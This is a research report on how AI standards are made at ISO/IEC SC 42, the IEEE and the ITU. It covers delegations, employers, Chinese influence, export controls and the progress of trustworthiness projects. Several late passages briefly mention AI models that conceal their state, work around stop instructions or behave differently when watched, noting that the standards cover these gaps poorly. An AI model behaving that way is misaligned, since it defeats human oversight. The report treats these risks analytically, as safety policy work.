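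Chinese delegates could vote together for weak proposals even if they rarely block any. China's reporting form and reward schemes give them more reason to support projects than to oppose them, so pressure from Beijing would be easier to find in votes for Chinese proposals than in objections to foreign ones.

### India, the United States and Germany

Other countries also decide their positions at home, but through different organisations. In India, a committee at BIS, the public standards body, decides the position. In the United States, a company-led group called INCITS decides the position on AI, and ANSI casts the vote. Germany's standards body, DIN, is private and receives about 10% of its budget from public authorities, according to Rühlig.

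| | China | India | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the national committee | A state institute | A public standards body | Companies, through INCITS | A private standards body |
| Experts registered with SC 42 | 106 in July 2025 | 37 in August 2024 | ISO publishes no figure | ISO publishes no figure |
| ISO committees joined, March 2025 | 778 | Not in Clingendael's list | 562 | 721 |

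India is unusually open about whether its registered experts stay active. In 2024, BIS checked which of them were still active and proposed to remove those who did not respond by 16 August, with a final decision at a committee meeting in September. It marked 36 of the 77 registrations on its list for removal because the expert had not responded. The 77 registrations covered 37 people, including one awaiting approval, and 20 of the 37 had not responded for any group they had joined.

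Nine of the 17 Indian experts in WG 3, the trustworthiness group, had stopped responding. India's only expert on functional safety had also stopped responding, and BIS noted that it needed to find others.

Many of China's 106 registered experts may also be inactive. If they went silent at the same rate as India's, about 49 would be active. India held five editor posts on the October 2024 lists and China held three, although China's registered delegation was almost three times as large. Even allowing for the gaps in those lists, a large delegation does not guarantee a proportionate share of the drafting.

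BIS gave its experts priorities too. It kept several to work on Indian proposals, such as one on testing and another on generative AI applications. India therefore shares China's interest in leading projects, but BIS also checked whether experts were contributing before renewing their places.

American and German delegates depend more on their employers. Rühlig found that companies in the United States and Europe pay for most of their own participation and receive little state support beyond, for example, part of their travel costs. This arrangement weakens continuity because an employer can reassign an expert at any time. The US-China Business Council recommended steady funding for American government experts because a standard can take two to four years to complete, and someone who attends for only one year cannot follow it to the end.

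Government staff can still take part when companies lead. In 2022, an employee of NIST, the US standards agency, was convening SC 42's data group. Rühlig reports that practitioners in every country regard conflicts between companies from the same country as normal, so company leadership does not produce a single national interest. A group such as INCITS has to resolve those conflicts or leave its delegates with little to say. In Europe, Clingendael found that the variety of national committees and interests slows agreement.

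### National positions and expert judgement

There is a good case for treating coordination as ordinary national representation, since someone has to decide how to use a country's single vote. The US-China Business Council criticised government pressure on voters, but it also recommended that China make more use of mirror committees because a better-coordinated position would be more credible. A committee of companies, researchers and officials may also notice problems that a single employer would miss.

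Experts in a working group are supposed to contribute their own technical judgement, but instructions can discourage them from doing so. An engineer who thinks a national proposal is flawed may stay quiet if the national committee has listed it as a target and the employer expects a reward. Sheehan and colleagues regard forced voting as a serious violation of the principle that the best technology should win.

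Teleanu's interviews offer some evidence that incentives have this effect. Participants from many countries submit weak proposals, but interviewees thought that participants from outside China found it easier to drop a proposal after others had identified its flaws. This would be expected if Chinese participants missed a target or lost a payment by withdrawing one. Inexperience is another possible reason, and some interviewees had seen Chinese proposals improve as participants received training.

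Coordination is therefore most legitimate in a national ballot, where a company that wants to influence its country's vote should have to persuade the national committee. It is most worrying during drafting, because other members of a working group need to know that the company's expert can admit a mistake or accept a better idea from another country.

The most direct test would compare what the same experts say at home and abroad. If Chinese engineers criticised a draft in the national committee but defended it without reservation in SC 42, that would suggest they were following a national position. A researcher without access to SC 42's working papers could search the ITU's public list of contributions for Chinese companies backing rival proposals, then ask a member organisation for the texts. If rival proposals were common among American, Japanese and Korean companies but almost absent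 among Chinese ones working on the same subjects, the claim that China suppresses disagreement would have much better support.

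## Identifying the companies behind the delegates

Wael William Diab, SC 42's chair, counts as American in the committee's records, but a count by employer would assign the chair to a Chinese company. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists Diab as a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, Huawei's American subsidiary. In *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) described Diab as a senior director at Huawei. They saw the appointment as chair as partial compensation for China after ANSI won a contested election for the secretariat.

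ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's officer table lists each officer's national body but not their employer. National bodies often omit employers too. In its *ICTSCC Annual Report 2024*, the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) credits leadership posts to "NSAI experts" without saying who employs them.

### Coding the employer

A useful record has separate columns for the national body, the employer, the employer's parent company and anyone else who pays for the work. It also needs the date of each source, because people change jobs and old biographies stay online. If no source names an employer, the entry should be "not found" rather than a guess based on the country.

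The parent column matters most for subsidiaries. The ITU classifies Futurewei as American, for example, so a researcher should record that in one column and enter its parent company, Huawei, and the parent's country, China, in two others. Totals by country will then match the ITU's, and the researcher can also calculate totals by corporate group.

National rosters are the best starting point. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives an employer for most of the Indian experts it registers with ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The roster for the US mirror committee mainly lists organisations. Of the 42 participants in an April 2024 copy, only two appear to be individuals. Conference and workshop biographies fill some of the gaps.

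A single biography can mislead about a delegate's affiliation. XML Press' *David Filip* describes Filip, the convenor of the trustworthiness group, WG 3, as a research fellow at Trinity College Dublin. But according to his biography for CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, he joined Huawei in January 2021 as its strategist for JTC 1. Someone who found only the first page would record WG 3 as led by an academic. Ireland has led the group since 2018, so Huawei may have hired a sitting convenor, which can give a company a post without any vote in the committee.

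People also change delegations. RegHorizon's *Marta Janczarski* describes Janczarski as a Canadian expert and the newly elected editor of ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard. NSAI's *ICTSCC Annual Report 2021* records her joining Ireland's committee and counts the same editorship as Irish. The post apparently moved from Canada's total to Ireland's because she changed delegations.

Consultants are harder to code. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* lists Harm Ellens, who helps to coordinate WG 3's plans for future work, as a director of AI advisory services with public and private clients across the Asia-Pacific region. Colin Crone, who edited a standard on the data life cycle, runs a British consultancy that advises on AI frameworks, according to biographies from another ISO/IEC JTC 1 workshop. A client could be paying for a consultant's standards work, or the consultant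 could be covering the cost, since a new standard creates demand for advice on how to meet it. A researcher should record the consultancy as the employer and leave the payer blank unless a source identifies one.

BIS uses the phrase "in a personal capacity" for four of its 37 experts, including C. Anantaram, who edits the disputed project on reliability. The phrase means that Anantaram does not represent an organisation, but it doesn't rule out support from one.

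### SC 42's officers and trustworthiness editors

The 2025 officer table has 19 posts, held by 18 people. A first search of committee papers, company pages and workshop biographies gives employers for six of them:

| Post | Country listed | Employer | Employer's home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | United States | Futurewei (Huawei) | China |
| Committee manager | United States | ANSI | United States |
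| WG 3 convenor | Ireland | Huawei | China |
| WG 3 secretary and JWG 7 convenor | Ireland | NSAI (probable) | Ireland |
| JWG 2 convenor | United Kingdom | Dragonfly | Not found |
| JWG 4 convenor | Italy | NVIDIA | United States |
| Other 12 posts | Various | Not found | Not found |

Four of the six officers work for companies, and at least three of those companies are headquartered outside the country listed beside the officer's name. The listed country is therefore a poor guide to corporate sponsorship in this group.

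The Huawei group employs at least two of the 18 officers, or 11%. Its share of the six officers whose employers are known is 33%, but that figure is probably too high, because people with senior corporate jobs are more likely to have a public biography. Both figures also depend on how current the sources are. ANSI's notice about Diab dates from September 2026, while Filip's biography has no date.

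These posts are important for AI safety, but employment alone does not show that Huawei directs either officer. Only one of the trustworthiness editors whom SC 42 renewed at Versailles came from China, so there is no sign that Huawei used the posts to install Chinese editors. Huawei may value the posts for other reasons, such as learning early what the committee plans.

Editors' employers are even harder to find. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, names ten editors of current trustworthiness projects:

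| Subject | Editor's employer |
|---|---|
| Robustness of neural networks | Numalis |
| Bias | Dragonfly |
| Benchmarking of AI quality | Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur |
| Reliability | None given (personal capacity) |
| Ethics, explainability, quality, transparency, human oversight and nudging | Not found |

None of the three employers found so far is a large AI developer. But six of the ten editors have not yet been coded, so large developers could employ anywhere from none of them to more than half.

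India's list is much more complete. BIS names five experts as project editors, and Anantaram is a sixth. One works for Intel India and edits the document on verifying and validating AI systems. Another works for ABB India, part of a Swiss engineering group, and leads the guidance on generative AI applications. The others are at the Indian company Infosys, a university and an organisation that BIS identifies only as "DSF". Some of India's gains in editors are therefore also gains for foreign multinationals with Indian staff.

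### One company in several delegations

Matching the American roster against the other sources shows at least four companies with staff in more than one national group:

| Company | National groups | Evidence outside its home country |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China, United States, Ireland | Futurewei belongs to the US committee, and Filip heads the Irish delegation |
| Intel | United States, India | An Indian project editor |
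| NVIDIA | United States, Italy | The convenor on functional safety |
| HP | United States, Belgium | The chair of the Belgian committee for JTC 1 |

The Belgian example comes from an ANSI biography and concerns JTC 1 as a whole, so HP may not have a Belgian expert in SC 42. A company can acquire such a presence through hiring. Riccardo Mariani worked on functional safety at Intel and at the Italian specialist Yogitech before joining NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Riccardo Mariani*, he is the company's head of industry safety, convenes the functional safety group and leads the group's main project.

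The American roster also includes five foreign subsidiaries among its 25 companies: Futurewei, Nokia of America, Philips, Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories and Hitachi Vantara. Accenture, which is incorporated in Ireland, would be a sixth if companies were classified by place of incorporation. Foreign companies also contribute to Chinese standards work. Ding and colleagues list the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic among the contributors to China's 2018 white paper on AI standards.

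A company with staff in three delegations gains more influence in working groups, where its employees can make the same argument from several delegations, than in votes. It does not get three votes, because each national committee has other members. Ireland's AI committee, for example, had 46 members in 2024. A multinational with staff in five delegations could also, in principle, supply all the experts a new project needs under the five-expert rule. The public record contains no example of this, but a researcher who recorded only the experts' countries would miss any case that occurred.

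A company can also reach the committee without joining a national group. Google was not on the American roster, but one of its senior engineers, Peter Mattson, founded and leads MLCommons, which can propose standards as a liaison. The leading American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not on the roster either, even though the committee was developing standards that auditors may one day apply to frontier models.

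### How the IEEE differs

The IEEE runs individual and entity projects. In an individual project, each person has a vote, so a company can gain influence by encouraging several employees to join, although the IEEE has a rule against dominance by one interest. In an entity project, each organisation has one vote however many people it sends.

Entity and individual projects also differ in cost. To vote in an entity project, an organisation pays for corporate membership as well as its delegates' time. Anyone can join an individual working group's discussions for free, but voting in the final ballot requires a personal membership or a fee. A supporter can therefore fund an academic or campaigner in an individual project fairly cheaply. The IEEE asks participants to declare their affiliation, which covers both their employer and anyone who pays for their participation. In older IEEE papers, the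 "sponsor" of a standard is the committee that oversaw it, not a company that financed it.

The IEEE Computer Society's AI committee had 73 active projects in autumn 2026, according to IEEE. The list gives the type, scope and stage of each one, so it's possible to compare what companies and individuals work on:

| | Entity projects | Individual projects |
|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 48 | 25 |
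| Mainly about safety, risk, fairness, privacy or ethics | 5 (10%) | 8 (32%) |
| The same, plus testing and evaluating AI | 12 (25%) | 11 (44%) |
| About electric power | 8 (17%) | 0 |
| In ballot or final review | 13 (27%) | 6 (24%) |

Individual projects are about three times as likely as entity projects to concentrate on safety or ethics. Counting evaluation as a safety subject narrows the gap but doesn't close it. One individual project covers safeguards against malicious use and rogue AI, and others cover child safety in generative models and discrimination in automated decisions. The entity projects include vulnerability tests for computer vision and guidelines on generative AI risk, but most describe how to build or deploy systems in a particular industry.

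The 7000 series is the IEEE's best-known set of standards on ethics. The committee's list includes five projects numbered in the 7000s, all of them individual projects. Three would set out how organisations should oversee AI ethics and certify people to do it, and one covers the security and trustworthiness of generative models. The fifth is about reducing food waste in schools, so researchers need to read the titles to tell which projects concern ethics. The list also leaves out 7000-series projects run by other IEEE committees, such as the one that produced the standard on algorithmic bias.

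All five were still at the drafting stage. Three of the five company projects on trust-related subjects had reached ballot or final review, compared with two of the eight individual ones. The company projects may have been further along because companies can give their delegates more time, or because the projects started earlier. The list excludes finished and abandoned projects, so it can't show which type succeeds more often.

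It also doesn't show how many projects Chinese companies lead, because it omits chairs, companies and countries. The eight projects on electricity grids suggest that utilities or their suppliers are heavily involved, but not which countries they come from. Shenzhen's plan to reward a Lenovo subsidiary for its work on AI servers is one documented link between Chinese public money and an IEEE standard. Other names are easier to find once a standard is published, because its opening pages usually list the working group's officers and members and the people or organisations that voted. If members took part as individuals, a researcher still has to match their names to employers. Projects that failed have no such list.

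### Industry's share of the seats

Companies are the largest group on each of the three national lists that allow a count, while consumer organisations are on none of them:

| | US mirror committee, 2024 | India's SC 42 experts, 2024 | Contributors to China's AI standards white paper, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, including state-owned ones | 25 (60%) | 16 (43%) | 21 (70%) |
| Universities | 2 | 5 | 5 |
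| Government bodies and public institutes | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Non-profit AI groups | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 42 organisations | 37 people | 30 organisations |

The columns use different units, and contributing to a white paper is not the same as sitting on a committee, so small differences between countries mean little. Names can also be misleading. For example, the Consumer Technology Association, on the American roster, represents manufacturers. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was the only American participant concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. India's four non-profit experts all came from Wadhwani AI, which develops AI systems itself.

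Registration lists also understate industry's role if other experts drop out more often than company experts. In India, 10 of the 16 company experts were still active when BIS checked (63%), compared with seven of the other 21 (33%). Companies therefore supplied 43% of the registered experts but 59% of the active ones. All four Wadhwani AI experts had stopped responding, as had both experts from the trade association NASSCOM. These figures cover one country at one moment, but they suggest that counting registered experts can make a committee look more balanced than its working meetings are.

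CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European AI committee, would make a useful comparison. According to StandICT.eu's *James Davenport*, Davenport convenes the JTC 21 working group for standards on bias and dataset quality. Davenport is also a StandICT.eu fellow, so recording only Davenport's employer would miss a public sponsor. A fair count of JTC 21 would separate company staff, consultants, academics and civil society, and note who holds a fellowship.

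Industry representatives reply that the people who build systems know which requirements will work. Wilson (2020) made this case on behalf of a trade association of more than 70 technology companies in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Wilson argued that companies support their technical proposals with large investments in research, and that experts then judge the proposals on merit. Davenport similarly values European standards because their authors are "practitioners who know what is meaningful in practice".

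Evidence supports part of this. Filip reported in 2024 that the project on statistical methods for testing neural networks had cancelled two meetings because nobody had submitted contributions. A company willing to pay an engineer for that work would have helped a safety standard advance. Experience of designing chips and vehicles is also hard to replace in work on functional safety.

Companies that pay to write a standard often have to comply with it, and they save money if its requirements are weak. People whom an AI system might wrongly refuse a loan or a job would benefit from stronger requirements, but they rarely have an employer who will send them to meetings. Companies' technical knowledge is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't justify leaving consumer groups off the national lists.

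### Export controls and empty chairs

Some American companies stayed away from standards meetings because of US export rules. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. Sharing technical information can count as an export, so an engineer who explained a proposal to a working group that included Huawei might have needed a licence.

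A temporary licence from the same month did allow some work with Huawei on 5G, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), by the law firm Wiley. Wilson testified that this guidance made matters worse, because its wording kept American companies out of any technology standards body that a listed company had joined. She said that American participation fell in important bodies and that Huawei strengthened its position. Her association wanted the rules changed and gave no attendance figures, so her testimony is better evidence that these shifts happened than of how large they were.

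The department revised the rules in June 2020, September 2022 and July 2024. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024), the last revision widened the definition of standards work and exempted certain technology and software that companies release for that work, even to organisations on the Entity List. (BIS here is the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, not India's standards body.) In the Federal Register (2024), the department said it wanted to stop export controls and worries about compliance from discouraging American participation and leadership.

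SC 42 was unusually exposed to this problem. Huawei had staff in the Chinese delegation, its American subsidiary employed the chair, and by 2021 it also employed the convenor of the working group on trustworthiness. A company with cautious lawyers could not have avoided Huawei by having its staff skip a few sessions. SC 42's October 2020 renewal list had no American editors, which fits Wilson's account. But the list a year earlier had only two, so the drop is too small to prove it, and the pandemic disrupted the same period.

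Attendance lists would allow a better test, because a researcher could compare committees that Huawei attended with similar ones that it did not. Suppose the number of American companies fell from 20 to 12 in the first group after May 2019 and from 20 to 17 in the second. The rules would then explain about five of the eight companies lost in the first group. The pandemic affected both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. Repeating the comparison after July 2024 would show whether the companies came back.

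## Following AI safety and trustworthiness topics from proposal to publication

Who attends committee meetings and who employs them matter for AI safety only if they affect which subjects become standards and what those standards contain. The most direct way to check this is to follow individual projects from the first proposal to the published text, noting who objected and how long each stage took.

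### Seventeen projects

The table below covers 17 SC 42 projects on trustworthiness, including safety and testing. Most of the details come from the Versailles resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee's 2025 business plan and BIS's *Overview of LITD 30, Stages of development of standard*. The BIS document is a list of about 40 projects that Indian officials compiled in late 2024. A blank means these documents don't give the information.

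| Subject and document | Proposer | Editor's country | Recorded objections | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability (TS 8200) | | China | | Published 2024 |
| Treating bias (TS 12791) | | United Kingdom | | Published October 2024 |
| Impact assessment (42005) | | Germany | | Published May 2025 |
| Explainability (TS 6254) | | South Korea | | Published September 2025 |
| Transparency (12792) | | Austria | | Unpublished in September 2025 |
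| Robustness, statistical methods (24029-3) | | France | | Working draft, October 2024 |
| Human oversight (42105) | | Japan | | Working draft, October 2024 |
| Ethics and societal concerns (TS 22443) | | Sweden | | Working draft, October 2024 |
| Quality models (25059, revision) | | Canada | United Kingdom, to a longer timetable | Working draft, October 2024 |
| Benchmarking of quality (TR 42106) | India | India | | Working draft, October 2024 |
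| Overview of AI testing (TS 42119-2) | | South Korea | | Working draft, October 2024 |
| Verification and validation (TS 42119-3) | India | India | | Committee draft, October 2024 |
| Functional safety (TS 22440 series) | | Italy | | Awaiting ballots, September 2025 |
| Measuring uncertainty (TS 25223) | | Germany | None | Working draft, October 2024 |
| Incident reporting | | | | New project in the year to September 2025 |
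| Generative AI risks (TS 25568) | China | China | | Committee draft, May 2026 |
| Reliability (TS 25570) | India | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Working draft, May 2026 |

Only four of the 17 rows in the table list a proposer. India identified three projects as its own, and a draft of the Chinese proposal on generative AI is online. The objections column is also incomplete because it draws only on the 2024 plenary papers, so a blank there doesn't mean that every country agreed.

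SC 42 had published four of these documents by September 2025, with editors from China, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Most of the others were late. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) scheduled the functional safety series to circulate for comment by April 2025 and to be published in April 2026, but by September 2025 the group had not yet held either of its ballots. SC 42 also moved the verification document's publication date from July 2025 to July 2026. At Versailles it gave five projects more time, three of them on trustworthiness or testing.

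Many ideas go no further than a preliminary item, a study that may lead to a proposal. In Seoul in April 2024, SC 42 registered three preliminary items in its trustworthiness group: a South Korean-edited item on "fact labels" for AI systems, a French-edited extension of the robustness work, and India's reliability project. Six months later, only the Indian project was ready for a ballot.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed incident reporting as a new area in 2025 without saying who had suggested it, so a researcher could easily name the wrong proposer. The OECD monitors AI incidents and has brought SC 42 a project, but these facts don't show that it suggested this area. Its only nominee in the 2024 resolutions was the proposed editor of a standard on healthcare terminology.

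### Six ballot requests at Versailles

At the October 2024 plenary in Versailles, SC 42 asked its committee manager to open ballots on six new projects. Five of the requests drew objections, but all six went ahead.

| Proposed project | Editor's country | Objections | Abstentions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | 7 | On SC 42's list of new areas in September 2025 |
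| Removing identities from training data | India | United States | 1 | Not found under this name |
| Assessing reliability | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | 3 | Became TS 25570 |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | 2 | Not found under this name |
| Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 | Became project 25589 |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 4 | Became project 25590 |

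At least four of the six proposals became projects, including the one with the most objections. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications* went to ballot on 11 November 2024, and SC 42 listed the subject among its new areas in September 2025.

The two missing projects may have continued as TS 25569 and TS 25571, two approved specifications that SC 42's health informatics group planned to review. The business plan does not give their titles, but their numbers fall on either side of the reliability project's, and both missing projects were technical specifications from the same meeting. A search of ISO's catalogue would show whether they are the same projects.

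At the Seoul plenary six months earlier, SC 42 requested four ballots, and only one drew an objection. The United States opposed a second ballot on guidance for lightweight AI systems, a project with a South Korean editor. The project was at the working draft stage by October, so it evidently passed. Across the two meetings, all four unopposed proposals became projects, as did at least four of the six that drew objections.

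These figures suggest that an objection at a plenary is a weak obstacle. They don't show how countries voted in the ballots, because a country may object to opening a ballot and later vote yes, or stay silent and later vote no. Brazil abstained on all six Versailles requests, perhaps because its national committee had not yet settled its positions.

### Why did the United States and the United Kingdom object?

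The resolutions do not include reasons for the objections. Each country objected to four of the six requests. The United States objected to the three Indian proposals and the Chinese one, but six requests are too few to show that it was opposing those two countries. Four requests picked at random would include all three Indian proposals one time in five.

Other evidence weakens a geopolitical explanation. In Seoul, nobody objected to a proposal on measuring AI performance that a Chinese and an American expert were to edit together. The United Kingdom opposed the Chinese proposal at Versailles, but it also objected to giving more time to two existing projects, one with a German editor and one with a Canadian editor. The United Kingdom may have thought that SC 42 was taking on more work than it could finish. The committee listed this as a challenge in 2024 and set up a group on best practices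 for new proposals.

Overlap is another likely reason, and the only one SC 42 stated in these papers. In Seoul, the committee asked that a proposal on testing machine learning, from JTC 1's software engineering committee, not go forward because SC 42 was already working on a similar document.

India's reliability project may have raised the same concern. Its method is statistical, and SC 42 was already writing a standard on statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks. Nobody had objected when the committee registered reliability as a preliminary item in April. By the time the project reached Versailles, it had a more precise title, and BIS reported that all the members had agreed to it. According to BIS, when an Indian committee member suggested calling the project a "framework", the editor, C. Anantaram, replied that it would only provide methods and mechanisms.

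ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* went to ballot on 4 November 2024. It passed, but it was still at the working draft stage on 27 May 2026. The British delegation opposed it, but StandICT.eu, the European programme that pays for fellowships, lists a UK-based fellow on the project. European public money may therefore have supported work on an Indian proposal that three European countries declined to back.

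The written comments countries submit with their ballots would be the best evidence of their reasons. SC 42 shares these only with members, but a national body may discuss them in its own papers. BIS has posted agendas and minutes from before and after Versailles that follow each Indian proposal, so these are the best place to start. The committee next met in Delhi in April 2025, and the resolutions from that meeting would show whether the high rate of objections at Versailles was unusual.

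### What TS 8200 covers

Of the documents SC 42 has published, TS 8200 is the best test of whether a Chinese editor produces a Chinese standard. It concerns the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in what a system is doing. Its scope has four parts:

- observing what state the system is in and moving it to another state
- transferring control, and what the transfer costs
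- reacting to uncertainty while control is changing hands
- verifying and validating that all this works

Under this approach, when a self-driving lorry enters thick fog, for example, the operator must be able to see that the lorry is still driving itself and that its sensors are becoming less reliable. The developer must have planned how the driver takes over, how long that takes, and what the lorry does if the driver doesn't respond. Someone must also test the handover before the lorry goes on the road.

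Nothing in that scope particularly favours China. Chinese companies make many vehicles and robots, so they would benefit from a standard that suits their products, but so would German and Japanese manufacturers. The details could still serve a national interest, for example if the document treated one company's control design as the normal case. To check, a researcher would need to buy the text, list its requirements and find out which companies already met them.

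SC 42's later decisions are stronger evidence that other countries accepted the document. In Seoul, the committee revised the scope of its guidance on human oversight, which a Japanese expert edits, to say that the guidance extends TS 8200. No country objected, although members who thought the Chinese-edited specification was biased would have had good reason to oppose building on it.

A more important limitation for AI safety is that the scope covers systems that pass control to a human when asked but does not mention systems that conceal their state or work around an instruction to stop. Those problems need different methods, such as monitoring and tests that give a model a reason to deceive its supervisors.

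### China's proposal on generative AI risks

China's national body, SAC, drafted its proposal on generative AI in April 2024. SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) lists Qing An as the proposed project leader and gives an Alibaba email address. The ballot opened on 29 October. The official form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), instead lists SC 42 itself as the proposer and the committee manager at ANSI as the contact.

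The project leader, the scope and nearly all of the justification stayed the same. The change of proposer has an innocent explanation, since a planning group in WG 3 had worked on the outline in between. But anyone who counted proposals using official ballot forms would miss China's role. The forms could also hide the origin of other projects that a working group recommends, including India's.

The ballot was not among those requested in the Seoul or Versailles resolutions either, so SC 42 must have authorised it in some other way. Plenary resolutions are therefore an incomplete list of new proposals, and the six from Versailles do not cover all of that autumn's ballots.

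SAC argued that SC 42's risk management standard had no objectives specific to generative AI, that its management system standard had no controls for such systems, and that no standard identified who was responsible for each risk. The last gap is commercially important because companies such as Alibaba supply models that other businesses adapt, so they have an interest in how the document divides responsibility between a model's developer and the companies that use it.

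A June 2024 outline gives the clearest view of the content. It lists eight objectives, and several go further than older SC 42 documents towards the risks that concern developers of the most capable models:

- Under human autonomy, it covers "uncontrollable model autonomy", including models that learn to behave differently when humans are watching.
- Under catastrophic threats, it covers models that make information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to obtain, or that help with cyberattacks.
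- Under deception, it covers systems that manipulate people, encourage self-harm or recommend violence.

Some phrases do suggest a Chinese influence. Under the section on accuracy, content should be truthful and align with "mainstream social values", and another passage refers to "societal safety and stability". China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". If the final specification kept this wording, a company could meet part of an international standard on accuracy by suppressing true but unpopular statements.

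Other passages come from elsewhere. The outline warns of "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" and of emotional entanglement between people and AI systems, expressions that also appear in a draft guide to generative AI risks that NIST had released two months earlier. The drafters also asked for diversity among the people who label training data and for content that reflects varied preferences in society, which is in tension with the demand for mainstream values. The outline looks like a compilation of ideas from several countries, with a few Chinese additions.

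It was also far from finished. The drafters left less than two pages for assessing the likelihood and consequences of all eight kinds of risk, treating them and choosing controls. An auditor would need a test for deceptive behaviour, and specifying one is much harder than listing the behaviour as a risk.

SC 42 had planned to circulate a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* in August 2025 and publish the specification in January 2027. According to its catalogue entry, the committee draft stage began on 8 May 2026, more than eight months late. If the remaining steps take as long as SC 42 originally planned, the specification will come out around October 2027.

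Even so, the Chinese project is a stage ahead of India's reliability project, although the two went to ballot within a week of each other. China's larger delegation, the three objections to the Indian project or the difficulty of the subject could explain the difference.

Chinese officials make the document sound more finished. Xinhua reported that the market regulator considered it the world's first international standards proposal on the governance of generative AI. This is plausible if "governance" is read narrowly, but SC 42 was already amending its terminology standard to cover generative AI. In People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), an expert at CESI said that Chinese companies could refer to the document directly in product development, content review and compliance. Companies that do so now would be relying on a draft that other countries can still change.

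National bodies received the committee draft in May 2026, so their experts can compare it with the June 2024 outline. The passages on mainstream values and model autonomy will be the most informative. If the passage on mainstream values is gone and the one on model autonomy is more specific, the committee process will have removed a national preference and improved the safety content.

### Has Europe adopted a Chinese standard?

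The same officials cite ISO/IEC 5259-4, on managing data quality, as proof that other countries use China's work. 付 quotes CESI's deputy head as saying that "relevant" EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI systems comply with the rules. The National Data Administration went further, saying that the standard had become a reference for more than 30 European countries, according to Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026).

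None of these accounts specifies the European body, the date or the decision. Most likely, CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, adopted the ISO/IEC text as a European standard. Their members come from more than 30 countries and must publish each European standard as a national one, so a single decision could account for the whole figure.

Adoption of that kind would be a success, but it would not give the standard legal force under the EU's AI Act. A company can rely on a standard to show compliance with the Act only after the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A researcher can therefore look first for the standard in the CEN-CENELEC catalogue and then for its citation in the Official Journal.

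The two Chinese agencies also credit different bodies for 5259-4. CESI presents the standard as part of its own long-running work, while the data administration credits a national data committee that it guides. Exovera found a Chinese editor on the project in 2022, a year before China set up the data administration. Two agencies can each report the same international standard when officials gain from counting them.

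In 2024, the other editors of the series that includes 5259-4 came from Japan, South Korea and the United States. European use of 5259-4 would therefore be better evidence that the series is valuable than that China controls European rules.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

China's best-known influence on AI standards came at the ITU, where companies can submit proposals in their own name. In December 2019, the Financial Times reported from leaked documents that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards on facial recognition and video surveillance. Dahua makes surveillance cameras, ZTE sells equipment for the networks that carry the footage, and China Telecom operates such networks.

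The dispute was about what a technical standard should cover. Human rights lawyers told the newspaper that the drafts went beyond engineering into policy, because they set out uses for facial recognition and specified which data the systems should store. The campaign group Article 19 complained that almost no experts on human rights or data protection attended the meetings. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so the drafts could have shaped surveillance in countries that took little part in writing them.

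Comparing this with TS 8200 suggests that the committee and the topic matter more than the editor's nationality. Cameras from different manufacturers need a common format to exchange images, but not a standard that recommends police uses. In SC 42, a company would have had to persuade its own national committee to accept such material, and other countries would then have had to approve it by ballot. At the ITU, the work belonged to the multimedia group, where Chinese organisations later sponsored 80% of the contributions in a single year.

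A leaked draft is still weak evidence of what the ITU adopted. Its finished Recommendations are free to read, so a researcher can check whether each one lists police or workplace uses, which personal characteristics it specifies for recording, and whether it includes any privacy safeguards. The researcher can then ask a member for the original contribution. If the disputed passages appear only in the contribution, other members had them removed. If they also appear in the Recommendation, the company got the text it wanted.

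### What the committees are not writing

SC 42's programme covers many properties of AI systems but includes little on the most severe risks from the most capable models. BIS's October 2024 list contains no project on evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The new areas SC 42 reported in 2025 don't include one either.

The generative AI document comes closest to covering dangerous capabilities. Its outline includes an instruction for organisations to consider whether a model makes weapons information easier to find, but no test or threshold. A usable standard on dangerous capabilities would have to specify which tasks to give the model, how much help evaluators may give it, how to compare its performance with what a person could do using a search engine, and what result should stop a release.

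Loss of control gets similar treatment. SC 42 has the controllability specification, the guidance on human oversight and a few lines on deceptive models in the generative AI outline, but none of its project titles refers to detecting models that hide their behaviour. The IEEE's project on safeguards against malicious use and rogue AI is closer to the subject, and individuals rather than companies are writing it.

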